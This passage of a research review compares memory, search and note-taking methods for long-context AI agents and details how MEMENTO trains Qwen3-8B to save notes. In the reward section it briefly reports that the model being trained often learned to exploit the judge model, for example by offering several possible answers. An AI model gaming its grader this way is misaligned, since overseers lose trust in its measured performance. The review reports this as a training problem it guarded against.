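Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 100 to 85 on the single-needle test is a difference of three questions. The OOLONG texts were 1,024 to 65,536 tokens long, at most half the length of those Zhang and colleagues used, and context rot hurts a plain model less on shorter texts. The slowdown is too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per single-needle question with the text in its window, 89 seconds at depth one and 345 at depth two.

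A model that doesn't work directly with the text can answer from its training instead. DeepSeek did this in one depth-two failure. Asked for the special "magic numbers" hidden in a document, it replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

### Prepared memory and search pull in opposite directions

Peng ran the same methods with a weak, a mid-level and a strong model on one LoCoMo conversation. Mem0 stores extracted facts, while the coding agents Pi, Codex and Claude Code search the original conversation in a file. Only the agents could read the captions of shared photos, so the table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 88 questions whose evidence includes no photo.

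| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | 81 | 93 | 99 |
| Mem0 | 84 | 86 | 99 |
| Pi | 69 | 94 | 100 |
| Codex | 33 | 91 | 99 |
| Claude Code | 38 | 92 | 99 |

Mem0 helped only the weakest model, by about three questions. Searching the file hurt the weakest model badly but matched the full history with the other two. Over all 152 questions, Pi cost almost six times as much per question as the full history with GPT-4o-mini, but about 40 percent as much with Claude Opus 5.5.

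The test uses a single conversation, with one run per combination. Opus with the full history missed only one of the 88 questions, so no other method could improve on it by more than one question. A harder test might show differences between the methods again.

*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* reports a similar reversal on MEME, another set of memory questions. With GPT-4o-mini, searching the raw messages scored 39.3 percent and giving the model the full history scored 29.3. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, search scored 43.2 and the full history 63.2. The newer model was much better at using a complete history, but improved little when a search gave it only a few passages. On questions that combine several pieces of information, the full-history score rose from 10 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 59 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the search score rose from 19 to 21.

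In these tests, the full history fits in the window. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as the amount of text grows in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* They gave agents either raw books or books split into chapters, with one file that briefly describes each chapter. The table gives scores out of 100 on free-form English questions about novels. Each question concerns one book, which the agent may have to find among 20.

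| Harness and model | One book, raw | One book, with the list | 20 books, raw | 20 books, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 74.1 | 75.2 | 25.7 | 46.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 30.1 | 35.4 |

On one book, Codex gained almost nothing from the list. According to its records, it searched the raw text for the names in each question and read only the matching passages, which did the same job as the list. With 20 books, this search stopped working, and the list added 20.5 points, compared with 5.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which He and colleagues consider the weaker model. So the stronger agent gained less on the easy task and more on the hard one, as the curve predicts when its peak moves. The pattern did not hold on the Chinese questions, where the list made no clear difference with 20 books.

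GPT-5.4-mini also ran in another harness, Pi, where the list raised its multiple-choice score from 88.5 to 91.3. In Codex, the score rose from 89.4 to 89.8 with the list. How well the same model navigates can therefore depend on the harness.

These results support part of the 2023 forecast. Models have become much better at navigating long texts, as Peng's agents show. But they have also become better at doing so without a prepared structure, so the advantage of a tree or an index over raw search has not grown. DocNavRAG, for example, outperformed a simpler search agent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash but did slightly worse than it with GPT-5.5.

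### Notes from earlier tasks

Agents can also use memory to store lessons from their own past work, rather than to read a long document. Two studies of this use each measure the gain from memory for at least five models.

In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), each model wrote short lessons from practice tasks and then received all of its own lessons on 168 new tasks in simulated apps. The last column is the share of failures that the lessons removed.

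| Model | Tasks solved without lessons (%) | With all lessons | Gain in points | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | 11.3 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | 1.2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 9.5 | 47 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 2.9 | 38 |

The gains from lessons don't vary smoothly with the models' unaided scores, so being good at the task and being good at using notes seem to be partly separate abilities. Jayaram and colleagues describe GLM-5 as saturated and Gemma as too weak to apply the lessons, but Gemma did much better without lessons than gpt-oss-120b, which gained the most. They treat differences of less than about five tasks, or three points, as noise, and the differences for Gemma and GPT-5.5 are that small.

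The best amount of memory also differed between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with all 191 of its lessons, while gpt-oss-120b scored 55.4 percent with about 29 selected lessons and 51.2 percent with all 199. Irrelevant lessons apparently hurt the weaker model more.

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, found that memory helped the weaker models they tested and hurt the stronger ones. They had five models fix 99 bugs with the help of a short note about a similar bug that an agent had worked on earlier. The three models that solved at most 31 percent without memory gained between 1.0 and 4.1 points. The two that solved more than 47 percent lost points with every form of the memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5 to 39.4 percent. The loss remained even when the models received the note that the benchmark marks as the right one, so bad retrieval can't be the whole explanation.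 The researchers suggest that the note displaces the reasoning of a model that would have found the bug by itself.

The researchers ran each model once, but when they averaged three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, its gain fell from 4.1 points to 2.0. The eight bugs that Opus lost are harder to dismiss, but that result also needs a second run. Either way, the researchers are right to recommend testing each model briefly without memory before deciding whether to attach it.

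### Following the format, finding the text and using it

An agent can fail because it doesn't produce the reply its harness requires, because it looks in the wrong place, or because it misuses what it has found. A single score combines these failures, which change differently as models improve.

Format failures are the easiest to fix. Removing the instruction to write reasons repaired most of the 13-billion-parameter Llama's invalid replies, and a small change to the harness made Kimi K2's answers readable. A related failure is not using the tools. With GPT-4o-mini, Codex opened the conversation file for only three quarters of Peng's questions and Claude Code almost never did, so both often answered from the question alone. This accounts for much of their low scores, which are therefore weak evidence of how well the model searches.

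*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) scores a model's choice of where to look separately from its answer. Several models used the same lexical search on collections of documents. The page and document scores in the table measure how well the pages and documents each system identified match those containing the evidence. All figures are out of 100.

| Searcher | Correct answers | Questions spanning several pages | Right documents | Right pages |
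|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2 | 66.8 | 90.2 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 60.1 | 86.5 | 74.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 66.1 | 37.1 | 86.6 | 65.9 |
| People | 82.2 | 79.6 | 93.4 | 79.3 |

GLM-4.6V found the right documents as reliably as GPT-5 but was worse at finding the right pages, and it was far behind on questions that span several pages. People got the same overall score as Gemini 3 Pro but scored 12.8 points higher on these multi-page questions, even though they were barely better at finding the pages. So on these questions, much of the remaining difference between the best model and people comes from how well they combine the evidence.

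*EvalMem* (2026) tested seven conversational memory systems with three answering models on three datasets and attributed each error to writing, retrieval or answering. Retrieval was the most common source of error with every model on every dataset. In Sen and colleagues' dialogue tests, the choice between lexical and vector search mattered most for a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

*Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) compared three memory systems on shopping tasks with six dependent steps. GPT-5.5 gained the most from memory, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had no reliable gain. Retrieving more records did not mean using more of them. Acontext returned the most records, but the answers produced with it had the least in common with those records, and Mem0 did better with fewer.

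A newer or larger model is not always better at using the same evidence. *OmniMemBench* (2026) kept the stored and retrieved material fixed and replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score fell in all 13 configurations, by 0.8 to 9.9 points. In *MemDelta*, Kuan Wang compared vector search with giving the model the full history on LongMemEval. The two methods scored almost the same with GPT-4o-mini, the full history scored 14 points higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and search scored 31 points higher with Claude Sonnet. Given the full history, Sonnet wrongly replied to 63 percent of the questions that the conversation did not contain the information. Cutting the history to about 47,000 tokens reduced this to 41 percent. Sonnet's large gain from search therefore came mostly from its poor performance with the full history, which a ranking of models by general ability would not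 have predicted.

A stronger model can lose most of its advantage when it reads a memory that a weaker model wrote. Peng tested this with Zep, which turns a conversation into a graph of dated facts. When both models read the graph that GPT-4o-mini wrote, GPT-4o-mini answered 43 percent of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 45 percent. When they read the graph that Opus wrote, GPT-4o-mini answered 66 percent correctly and Opus answered 87 percent. The better graph therefore raised Opus's score by 42 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 23.

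The choice of model that writes the memory matters less when the memory only has to point to the text. In *RIT-RAG* (2026), a system that navigates documents by their tables of contents, accuracy varied by at most 1.4 points depending on which model wrote the tables, even when that was a small open model. A table of contents can leave out nearly everything and still lead the reading model to the right section, whereas an answer drawn from Zep's graph will lack any fact the graph omits.

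## Can training replace model size?

Most of the models in these comparisons were not trained for the harness they ran in. MemAgent's 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were, and they kept most of their accuracy on texts of millions of tokens. But MemAgent makes few decisions, because its harness feeds it the text in order. An agent that searches a book also has to decide what to look for and what to write down before its window fills. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make these decisions and compared it with a model almost 100 times its size.

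### An agent that chooses when to take notes

MEMENTO runs on Qwen3-8B with a window of about 20,000 tokens. The book stays outside the window, and the agent reads it with three tools: vector search over short sections, lexical search, and a command that opens a range of lines. A fourth tool saves a note of up to 400 tokens.

The model can save a note at any point and keep working in the same window. When the window fills, the harness starts a new one that contains only the question, the instructions and the five latest notes, so the model loses anything it has not written down. The instructions explain this and ask for notes on the findings so far and the remaining plan.

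Untrained models used the note tool badly. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues count the notes in a run as valid if every window except the last contains a note, there are fewer than five notes, the model does some other work before each one, and no two are nearly identical. GLM-5.3, an open model with 753 billion parameters, produced no valid notes in 12,000 trial runs. Qwen3-8B produced valid notes in about 6 percent of its runs, and otherwise tended to write the same note twice in a row.

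### Notes written in hindsight

Reinforcement learning makes successful behavior more frequent, so it has little to work with when a model almost never takes useful notes. The researchers therefore began with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples:

1. They ran GLM-5.3 in the harness and kept runs that ended in a correct answer, favoring those that had filled more than one window. They also kept a few wrong answers that GLM-5.3 had marked as doubtful.
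2. They deleted any notes from these runs, showed GLM-5.3 the complete record, and asked it to write the notes the agent should have saved. The searches and answers stayed the same.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 of the resulting runs.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning on 17,000 questions about 600 books.

In step 2, GLM-5.3's input showed which findings the rest of the run would use. Qwen3-8B doesn't have this information when it writes its own notes, which is one reason to have it practice in step 4.

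### The reward

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question 16 times, using up to three windows per attempt. Each attempt earns the reward

$$R = \lambda_F F + F\left(Y + \lambda_M M + \lambda_C\left[1 - (Y - p)^2\right]\right)$$

- $F$ is 1 if the harness can read the answer and the model's stated confidence, and finds no attempt to trick the judge. Otherwise it is 0, and so is the whole reward.
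- $Y$ is 1 if a judge model accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- $M$ is 1 if all the notes are valid and 0 if they aren't.
- $p$ is the stated confidence, which has five levels from "very low" (0) to "very high" (1).
- $\lambda_F$, $\lambda_M$ and $\lambda_C$ set the weight of the format, the notes and the confidence. The weight on confidence was 0.10 for the first 160 training steps and 0.25 for the last 62.

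The term in square brackets rewards the model for reporting its confidence honestly. A wrong answer earns 0 on this term if the model was fully confident and 1 if it had no confidence. At medium confidence, right and wrong answers both earn 0.75.

The check for tricks was necessary because the model often learned to exploit the judge in early experiments. The check rejects answers that offer several possibilities or contain meaningless characters. A different and much larger judge graded the final tests.

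As in MemAgent, every step in an attempt receives the same credit. Yue, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this in *Mem-T* for agents that remember streams of messages. Their training rewards or penalizes the memories that the agent built from the messages relevant to each answer, according to that answer's result. The trained agent scored up to 14.92 percent higher than systems such as A-Mem and Mem0.

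### Folding and retrying

Training used only complete restarts. In testing, the harness could also fold the context, replacing everything up to the latest note with the saved notes and keeping the later steps word for word. Folding scored 66.3 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for restarts, and used 4.7 percent fewer tokens.

The harness can also restart from the saved notes. If the model gives an answer with less than "very high" confidence, the harness resumes from a note about halfway through the run and discards the work after it. A second retry resumes from the first note, and two more start from scratch. If no answer reaches "very high", the harness returns the one with the highest confidence.

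In one run, the model had to find where Josiah, a character in the novel *Beyond the Rocks*, travels after his health improves. Its third note recorded New York as a confirmed conclusion, and the model gave that answer with low confidence. The harness went back to the first of the three notes, which removed the mistaken conclusion, and the model correctly answered Paris on its second attempt.

### Results on four sets of books

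The test had 4,708 questions about some 160 books. NovelQA supplied 2,305 of the questions, LiteraryQA 1,940, NovelHopQA 426 and SagaScale 37. NovelHopQA asks multi-hop questions about novels. The researchers trained on other books from LiteraryQA, NovelHopQA and SagaScale, but did not train on NovelQA. All the agents in the table used folding and retries. The scores are percentages, and the cost is for the whole test.

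| System | LiteraryQA | NovelHopQA | NovelQA | All four sets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B agent, untrained | 35.2 | 29.1 | 39.8 | 36.9 | $37 |
| MEMENTO | 70.2 | 72.8 | 64.9 | 67.8 | $48 |
| GLM-5.3 agent | 71.2 | 43.4 | 72.1 | 69.3 | $448 |
| GLM-5.3, whole book | 76.6 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 74.3 | $1,270 |
| GPT-5.5 agent | 10.0 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 13.1 | $2,606 |
| GPT-5.5, whole book | 51.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 56.7 | $2,577 |

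Training raised the accuracy of MEMENTO, the small model, by 30.9 points, to within 1.5 points of the GLM-5.3 agent. The gap is this small because of NovelHopQA, where the GLM-5.3 agent did far worse than GLM-5.3 with the whole book. On the other three sets together, the GLM-5.3 agent scored 71.9 percent and MEMENTO scored 67.3 percent. On NovelQA, the only set MEMENTO had not trained on, the gap was 7.2 points. MEMENTO still gained 25 points there, so most of what it learned carried over to a new set of questions about books.

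GLM-5.3 with the whole book in its window remained the most accurate system. It scored 6.5 points higher than MEMENTO but cost about 26 times as much, while MEMENTO cost about one cent per question. The 54-fold cost difference between MEMENTO and GPT-5.5 is partly due to pricing, because the open models' costs assume renting eight graphics processors for $64 an hour, while GPT-5.5's cost uses OpenAI's retail prices.

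These costs also leave out training, whose two stages took about 1,025 processor-hours, or $8,200 at the same rental price. MEMENTO saves 8.5 cents per question compared with the GLM-5.3 agent, so it would have to answer about 96,000 questions to recover the cost of training. The true number is higher because the $8,200 excludes the GLM-5.3 runs that supplied the training examples.

### What each stage of training adds

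The next table shows how accuracy changed with training and with the harness. In the first column, the agent had a single context window and could not continue once that window was full.

| Model | One window | With folding | With folding and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 29.6 | 32.6 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuned only | 34.4 | 46.6 | 59.1 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.8 |

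Most of the gain from training appeared even when the agent had only one window, and so no notes to carry between windows. Training added 29 points in that setting, presumably because the agent learned to search better and answer in the required form. Folding then added 8.3 points for the trained model, compared with 3.0 for the untrained one.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning worked better together than either did alone. In a comparison that used folding but no retries or confidence reward, the model scored 42.4 percent with only fine-tuning, 57.5 percent with only reinforcement learning and 66.3 percent with both. Without fine-tuning first, the model nearly stopped restarting its window within 20 steps of reinforcement learning and never resumed. It had no useful notes to build on, so it learned to finish within one window. At the start of reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model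 restarted more than four times as often as the untrained model and accumulated errors from window to window. As training continued, its restarts fell to about 0.15 per run, then rose slightly.

Retries helped the fine-tuned model most, adding 12.5 points, but added only 1.0 point for the finished MEMENTO while using 43 percent of its tokens. By the end of training, the model gave low confidence to only 30 to 40 percent of its wrong answers, so most of its mistakes never led to a retry.

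### GPT-5.5 in the same harness

GPT-5.5 scored 13.1 percent on a sample of 337 questions. It never called the note tool, so it lost everything it had found each time the harness folded its context. It also gave an answer the harness could read in only 21.4 percent of its runs. The instructions require the last two lines to give the answer and one of five confidence levels in an exact format, and any other format scores zero.

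GPT-5.5 scored 13.1 percent before a correction for format and 57.1 percent after it. The researchers don't explain the correction, but 13.1 percent of 337 questions is 44 correct answers, and 44 out of 77 is 57.1 percent. The corrected score may therefore cover only the 77 questions with a readable answer. With 77 questions, the margin of error would be about 11 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5.5 and MEMENTO.

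GPT-5.5's averages also weight the three large sets almost equally, while the other systems' averages weight each set by its number of questions. Weighted by number of questions, GPT-5.5's score with the whole book would be 59.1 percent instead of 56.7.

An agent can do well here without taking notes as instructed. GLM-5.3 scored 69.3 percent, although only 1.2 percent of its attempts that required folding had valid notes. An agent doesn't need notes from an earlier window if it finds the evidence before its window fills or on a later attempt. GLM-5.3 used about twice as many tokens per question as MEMENTO.

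### When the harness orders the note

In Belcak and colleagues' tests, strong models lost little accuracy when the harness compacted their history. Even on FRAMES, the closest of their benchmarks to the book questions, GPT-5.6 Sol lost only about three points at a 16,000-token limit, which is smaller than MEMENTO's window. These results seem to conflict with GPT-5.5's failure, but the harness in those tests told the agent when to write notes.

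The two studies used different versions of GPT, so the comparison isn't exact, but the simplest explanation is that one harness required the note and the other made it optional. A direct test would run GPT-5.5 in MEMENTO's harness and require a note whenever the window is nearly full. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model should learn to manage its context together with the harness. Their results support this for a harness that lets the model decide whether to write a note.

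Results also depend on what the agent is told to write in its notes. Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked less well because they give equal weight to everything that has happened. The notes that worked best copied the task almost word for word, recorded what the agent was doing and planned to do next, and kept only the facts needed for the remaining work.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation. The researchers tested agents on long coding and research tasks in a harness that triggers a summary when the context reaches a set length. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, it made little difference whether this happened at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. They point out that such agents save their work in files, so they can reread most of what a summary leaves out. MEMENTO's agent can search the book again,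 but its conclusions exist only in its window and its notes.

The summaries did lose rules that appeared only in the instructions. One task told agents not to copy the original program, not to use the internet and to write an original version. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Requiring an agent to write a note therefore doesn't guarantee that the note contains what the agent needs. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, likewise finds that the difficulty depends on where the task's state is stored and how faithfully the agent carries the rest forward, as well as on length.

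Training also improves notes that the agent is required to write. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which the harness requires a summary whenever the window is nearly full. It trained both the summaries and the other steps with the same reward, based on whether the agent completes the task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after training, with summaries required in both cases.

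| Model | SWE-bench Verified, before | After | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, 30 billion parameters | 50.5 | 56.0 | 13.5 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 59.8 | 66.4 | 21.3 | 26.2 |

Summary quality alone has a large effect. When GLM-4.7-Flash did the coding, it solved 49.0 percent of the tasks with one model's summaries and 55.5 percent with another's. This difference of 13 tasks out of 200 is slightly larger than the gain from training.

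### A fine-tuned recursive model

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the same base model as MEMENTO's, to work as a recursive language model, which searches and divides the text by writing code. They trained it on 1,000 successful examples from the much larger Qwen3-Coder, using a different set of tasks from the tests. They focused on training the root model because answering a sub-call is much like ordinary question answering.

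| Benchmark | Recursive Qwen3-8B, untrained | Recursive Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Recursive Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 26.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 2.0 | 14.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 24.0 | 32.0 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 4.3 | 5.2 | 23.1 |

The abstract reports an average improvement of 28.3 percent from fine-tuning, which is about the median relative gain over the four benchmarks. The gains were 6 percentage points on CodeQA (three of 50 questions), 12 on BrowseComp-Plus (18 of 150), and 8 and 0.9 on the other two. Fine-tuning also cut the average cost on every benchmark because the model made fewer mistakes. On OOLONG, the cost fell from 19 to 4 cents per question.

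According to the abstract, the fine-tuned model also approaches GPT-5 on three of the tasks. The comparison is with GPT-5 without the recursive harness, and many of the texts were too long for its context window. With the harness, GPT-5 scored between 56 and 91 on all four tasks.

Fine-tuning closed between 5 and 33 percent of the gap between Qwen3-8B and the model it learned from. MEMENTO came much closer to GLM-5.3, but it was trained on six times as many examples, its training questions were similar to those in the test, and it had reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. With fine-tuning alone, MEMENTO was also far behind GLM-5.3.

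### Training on short texts and testing on long ones

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, ask whether solving each subproblem in its own context helps a model learn rules that work beyond its training examples. Their model is the one from Yang, Srebro and Li's earlier theory, which opens a new context for a subproblem and returns only the answer. Despite the shared name, it differs from the recursive language models that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab built, because it has no documents and writes no code.

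The researchers trained small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. The recursive model opens a new context for double(2), gets back 4, and continues until it reaches 7. The comparison model writes all the steps in one sequence. Both learned from calculations of up to 595 tokens and, with enough examples, were almost perfect on new ones in that range. On calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long, the recursive model was right 99.3 percent of the time and the comparison model 24.5 percent. On calculations more than five times as long, the figures were 76.4 and 9.7 percent.

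The model that had everything in its context had learned shortcuts. In one experiment, a value deep in the calculation always matched the final answer during training. When the two no longer matched, this model still copied the value 92.7 percent of the time. The recursive model, which doesn't have that value in its context when it writes the final answer, was right 87.3 percent of the time.

A document agent whose sub-calls each receive only one chunk might benefit in the same way. But Yang, Li and colleagues prove their guarantee only for subproblems that appeared in the model's training, and the root model of a document agent still receives a growing history.

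*Trained Agentic Context Management* provides the closest evidence on documents. It fine-tunes a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 with only two tools, one that reads a range of the text and one that starts a copy of the model on a subtask. Each copy has a limit of 8,000 tokens, and the training texts had at most 14,000. The table gives scores on OOLONG, whose questions depend on most of the text.

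| System | 10,000 tokens | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole text in the window | 71.8 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.6 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |

According to the paper, the small model is as strong as GPT-5.4 beyond 40,000 tokens, but at 160,000 tokens it was 9.2 points behind, or about three questions out of the 30 asked at each length. On RULER, which mostly tests finding facts, it scored 85.8 at 320,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 scored 95.4. In one RULER task, finding the most common words, the small model's score fell from 100 at 10,000 tokens to 18 at 320,000 because the model discarded too much when combining counts.

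Untrained models used these tools poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 used up $300 on a test of 100 questions by starting too many copies of itself, and its counts were still too high. Reinforcement learning improved the fine-tuned MEMENTO in every version of its harness but made the fine-tuned Qwen3.6 worse. Qwen3.6 settled on simpler strategies. The author suspects that training needs more computing power and a way to judge each copy against others doing similar work.

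### What remains untested

MEMENTO has answered only short questions about books in English. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues say they don't know whether its note-taking would work for web research, software or collections of documents. MEMENTO would probably do badly on a task like OOLONG, because a search agent with five short notes can't inspect and record every entry in a long list.

GLM-5.3 did not get the training that Qwen3-8B got, so the comparison is between a small model with that training and a large one without it. The large model might gain just as much from it. In *CompactionRL*, the 106-billion-parameter model gained about as much as the 30-billion-parameter one. The company behind GLM also used the method to train the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2.

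A change to the harness after training could undo some of the gain. MEMENTO still worked when the harness switched from restarts to folding, but the tools, the instructions and the layout of the window stayed the same. Even without such specific training, a small change can affect some models more than others. When Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each summary, two models scored about the same on replicating research papers, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. That test used only three papers, with two runs each. If a new note tool or a different search command required retraining MEMENTO, each change would cost about $8,000 at the rental price above.
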